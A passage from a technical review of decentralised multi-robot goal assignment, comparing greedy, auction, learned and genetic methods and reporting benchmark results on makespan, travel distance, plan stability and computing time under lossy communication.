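Batching helped most on a slow processor. On the RP2040, a cheap microcontroller, HIPC used 353 seconds of computing per mission, or about 88 seconds per robot, and each robot stood still while it computed. Batches of four cut the total computing to 142 seconds and the average time until a visit from 62 to 38 seconds. On the fast computer, the same batches delayed visits by 28%. The microcontroller result comes from only four layouts, and HIPC did more work with batching when goals arrived even faster. The result therefore shows that batching can reduce both computing and the time until a visit,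 but not how often it will.

### Coarser thresholds

In *Threshold Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Operations* (2019), robots use a falling threshold instead of searching for the goal with the largest gain:

1. The robots find the largest gain in the team by max-consensus and use it as the threshold.
2. A robot goes through the goals and takes one whose gain is at least the threshold, without checking whether another goal is better.
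3. When no robot can find such a goal, the threshold falls by a fixed fraction and the search continues.

A robot scores each goal at most once per threshold level, because with diminishing marginal gains, a goal that falls below the threshold can't meet it later. Several robots can also take different goals in the same round.

The size of each threshold cut limits the loss. If the threshold falls by a fraction d each time, any goal a robot takes has a gain of at least 1 − d times the largest one available. This lowers the proven minimum for greedy choice from 1/2 of the best total to (1 − d)/(2 − d), which is 47% with cuts of 10% and 33% with cuts of 50%. Goals worth less than the last threshold stay unassigned, which reduces the total slightly further. The cut works much like epsilon in the price auction.

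Whether thresholds save time depends on the number of goals. If the threshold falls by 10% at a time until it reaches 1% of its starting value, it passes through about 44 levels. With 50 goals, a robot then makes up to 2,200 evaluations, more than the 1,275 it would make by searching for the best remaining goal each time until it had taken all 50. With 1,000 goals, it makes at most 44,000 evaluations instead of 500,500. Cutting the threshold by 50% at a time would reduce the maximum for 50 goals to 350 evaluations, but the guarantee would be much weaker. For a team with a few dozen goals, a shorter bundle is a simpler way to save time.

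### Greedy choice with limited information

CBBA uses most of its rounds to carry bids across the network and undo conflicting choices. An agent can avoid both by permanently fixing its choice as soon as no agent it can hear has a better bid. *GCAA*, the algorithm in *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), works this way and finishes in at most as many steps as there are agents, even if the communication range is limited. With a hundred robots along a pipeline and a hundred goals, GCAA would need at most 100 steps, compared with CBBA's worst case of 9,900 rounds.

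The loss comes from agents that can't hear each other. In the paper's example, four agents choose between two goals, and several agents may work on the same goal. One agent takes the first goal with a bid of 7. Two others are out of contact with each other. Each takes the second goal, believing it will be alone there, and both get less than they expected. In CBBA, a relay would eventually have passed the bids between them, and one would have given up the second goal.

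*Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots with limited batteries. It too lets robots share a goal, so a robot's gain depends on who is already going there, and its bids go out of date as others are assigned. In each round, the robots recalculate their gains given the assignments they know to be fixed, exchange bids with the robots they can reach, settle conflicts and fix the winners. The team recomputes the whole assignment in every planning period using current positions and battery levels, so a poor choice need not last long.

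The loss from choosing goals with too little communication depends on how much the robots' work overlaps. Suppose a goal is worth 10 to the team if one robot goes and 12 if two go, and another goal is also worth 10. Two robots that can't hear each other may both choose the first goal, each expecting to add 10. The team then gets 12 instead of 20. If the second robot added 8 instead of 2, the team would get 18, and waiting for more messages would hardly be worthwhile.

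### Learned assignment

A graph neural network can replace the negotiation. It is a program with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets in advance. Each robot turns its costs into a list of numbers. It then sends its list to its neighbours and combines it with the lists it receives, repeats this a fixed number of times, and reads its goal from the result. The number of exchanges, and so most of the time per step, is known before the team starts, but nothing ensures that the robots' choices are compatible.

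In *Graph Neural Network for Decentralized Multi-Robot Goal Assignment*, Goarin and Loianno (2024) trained a graph neural network to copy the Hungarian method. They generated 22,000 problems with ten robots, ten goals, random costs and communication networks of varying density. The neural network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each goal, and the training penalised outputs that gave a goal to two robots or to none. After five exchanges, its accuracy was about 75% in sparse communication networks and over 82% in well-connected ones. Without further training, accuracy stayed above 70% for teams of up to 50 robots.

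This accuracy measures how well the chosen pairs match those in the best assignment, so it is a poor guide to the team's total. An assignment could have nearly the best total without sharing any pairs with the best assignment, and a single wrong pair could leave a goal unassigned. Goarin and Loianno also compared total costs. Their network did better than CBAA with the same number of exchanges, but it beat DHBA, in which every robot solves the whole table it has received, only when the robots could exchange very few messages.

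Tests on real robots show the same strengths and weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues ran a network of this kind outdoors on five robots, using less than half a millisecond of computing. The robots covered 87% of the goals with 40-byte messages and about 94% with 128-byte messages. When they covered all the goals, the total cost was within 0.05% of the best. But covering 94% of five goals means missing about 0.3 goals per run, so up to three runs in ten may have ended with two robots at the same goal. Zhou and colleagues report 20 runs, but the percentages probably include other trials, because 20 runs with five goals each would give whole percentages. If all five robots were in radio range of one another, each could have sent its five costs in 20 bytes and run the Hungarian method, which would have avoided all conflicts.

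*HIPPO-MAT* (Ratnabala, Peter and colleagues, 2025) instead used reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards and penalties, and penalized long trips and requests for the same goal as another agent. In simulations with up to 30 drones and ground robots and a steady supply of new goals, 92.5% of goals went to exactly one agent, and travel cost was 16.5% higher than with a central Hungarian method. Every agent again received data from all the others, so the agents could have found the Hungarian assignment themselves.

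The learned methods make more sense when information can't cross the network in time. *MAST* (2025) trains robots to choose goals and move towards them using only local information. It did better than a decentralised Hungarian method and succeeded in about 85% of cases. The Hungarian method loses its guarantee in that setting because each robot has rows only from robots within a few hops. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Submodular Action Selection* (2021) trained a network to copy an algorithm for choosing robots' movements. The network came close to the algorithm's results and ran faster in large teams.

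Conflicts remain the main weakness of learned methods. The planner that Goarin and colleagues flew on quadrotors gives each robot a nearby point to fly to instead of a goal, and updates that point as the robots move, so two robots heading for the same goal may still separate. In simulations, ten robots reached 86% of their goals in 10 seconds and 95% in 40 seconds. With 50 robots, the share reached in 40 seconds was 23.5% lower. A team could let a learned method choose first and then run a few rounds of bidding to settle any remaining conflicts, but this would use up some of the time saved.

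### Six methods on the same missions

The fullest comparison of these trade-offs is the benchmark that Lott and Honary published in September 2026. Four robots start along one edge of a 19 × 19 grid, and the mission ends when they have visited ten goals. The benchmark ran each method on the same 500 layouts under 25 communication conditions (perfect links, and eight levels each of independent loss, bursts and fading), for a total of 112,500 simulated missions.

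The methods were CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC, DMCHBA and DGA. In DMCHBA, each robot separately runs the Hungarian method with copied robots. DGA, the only method not mentioned earlier, is a genetic algorithm. Each robot keeps 30 complete plans for the whole team. At each update, it combines and randomly alters the better plans over 25 generations, then follows its own part of the best one. Robots also send each other the routes that have changed.

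This table shows averages over the 24 conditions with imperfect links. Distances are in grid steps. HIPC, PI and DGA used separate settings for the two objectives.

| Method | Makespan | Total distance | Messages per step travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.49 | 67.22 | 3.38 |
| DMCHBA | 24.78 | 89.99 | 2.08 |
| HIPC | 25.12 | 66.95 | 2.61 |
| CBAA | 26.02 | 96.42 | 5.19 |
| ACBBA | 26.91 | 95.73 | 3.71 |
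| PI | 29.05 | 105.92 | 2.48 |

The longest makespan is only 19% longer than the shortest, and DGA's is less than a third of a step shorter than DMCHBA's. DGA had the shortest makespan in 18 of the 24 conditions, HIPC in four and DMCHBA in two. The methods differ much more in total distance. HIPC and DGA had the two shortest distances in every condition, and PI travelled 58% further than HIPC, although it had ranked third on perfect links.

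Duplicate visits explain part of the difference. With the settings for total distance, the average number of arrivals per mission at a goal that a teammate had already visited was 1.2 with DGA, 1.3 with HIPC and 3.4 with PI. These averages don't show how the methods' performance changed with loss. As links got worse, HIPC's makespan grew least relative to its value on perfect links, so it caught up with the leaders at the highest loss rates.

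The ranking held in larger and smaller settings. Across 32 combinations of grid size, number of robots and link quality, DGA and DMCHBA stayed within 1.4% of the shortest makespan on average. Adding robots helped less as teams grew. On the largest grid, the last increase in team size shortened the makespan by only 1.5%, because each of the ten goals already had a robot close enough.

### Planning before the robots move

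A second test measured how well the methods settle a complete plan in advance. The robots stood still and started with the positions of all robots and goals. A plan counted as *viable* if every goal was in exactly one route, and as *stable* if it then stayed the same for 13 rounds in a row. Each attempt lasted at most 500 rounds. Lott and Honary left out CBAA, which can't plan several goals per robot. The counts are out of 100 layouts with ten goals, and the distances are medians over the 68 layouts in which all five methods reached a stable plan on perfect links.

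| Method | Viable / stable, perfect links | Viable / stable, 50% loss | Makespan | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCHBA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 22.5 | 70.0 |
| HIPC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| DGA | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 | 21.0 | 50.0 |
| ACBBA | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 | 40.0 | 61.5 |
| PI | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 | 48.0 | 56.0 |

DMCHBA's perfect record at 50% loss is not evidence that it tolerates lost messages, because it sends no messages of its own in this test. All the robots start with the same complete data and run the same program, so they get the same plan. HIPC does send messages, but it hardly depends on them because each robot can predict its teammates correctly from the shared data. In the missions, where robots relied on reports of their teammates' positions and finished goals, DMCHBA's makespan rose from 22.1 steps on perfect links to 24.9 at 40% loss.

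DGA failed for the opposite reason. In this test, its robots send each other whole plans split into pieces, and a robot can use a plan only if it has every piece. At 50% loss, a plan in four pieces arrives complete about once in 16 attempts. With 25 or 50 goals, DGA produced no viable plan even at 25% loss.

HIPC, ACBBA and PI have long makespans because they bid the distance a goal would add to a route, and the number of goals in a bundle was not limited here. In the missions, where bundles were limited to two goals when the objective was makespan, these methods came much closer to the best methods.

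### Computing time before and during the mission

The computing times are medians for planning before the mission and totals per mission for planning during it. Both are summed over the whole team and were measured on a laptop, with perfect communication links.

| Method | In advance, 10 goals | In advance, 50 goals | During a mission, 50 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMCHBA | 4.88 ms | 0.145 s | 0.96 s |
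| HIPC | 52.7 ms | 2.86 s | 1.03 s |
| ACBBA | 86.6 ms | 310 s | 0.26 s |
| PI | 166 ms | 60.8 s | 0.40 s |
| DGA | 1.346 s | 16.3 s | 36.9 s |
| CBAA | not tested | not tested | 0.087 s |

With ten goals, DMCHBA took about 1/276 of DGA's time and produced a makespan only 1.5 steps longer. The times include the 13 rounds needed to confirm that a plan is stable, or up to 500 rounds if it never becomes stable, so they are longer than the time a method needs to find its first plan. A method can also record a short time because it fails. At 50% loss, DGA's median time fell to 0.70 seconds only because it seldom received a plan to work on.

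ACBBA's time grew about 3,600-fold when the number of goals grew fivefold. A factor of 100 comes from the number of scorings per pass, which rises from 220 to 22,100 according to the formula. Longer routes also make each scoring slower, and many attempts probably reached the 500-round limit, since ACBBA's plans became less stable as goals were added.

During a mission with 50 goals, ACBBA is the second-fastest method, after CBAA. Lott and Honary limited its bundles to two goals there, which cuts the scorings per pass from 22,100 to 148. DMCHBA has no such limit and matches all the remaining goals each time. The two rankings mostly agreed at ten goals but were closer to reversed at 50, so a team that renews its assignment throughout the mission should choose by the time measured during missions.

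The benchmark did not count computing time towards the makespan, which favours DGA. On perfect links with ten goals, DGA's makespan was 21.93 steps and DMCHBA's was 22.10. One step takes about 1.6 seconds, so DGA's lead is roughly 0.3 seconds. DGA's computing took 9.6 seconds per mission, or 2.4 per robot, while DMCHBA's took 25 milliseconds for the whole team. If the robots had to stand still while they computed, DGA would finish later than DMCHBA. DGA is the better choice only if the robots can compute while they drive, or if distance matters more than time. Waiting does not add to total distance, so DGA's 67 steps against DMCHBA's 90 could well justify the extra computing, although HIPC achieves the same distance with much less computing.
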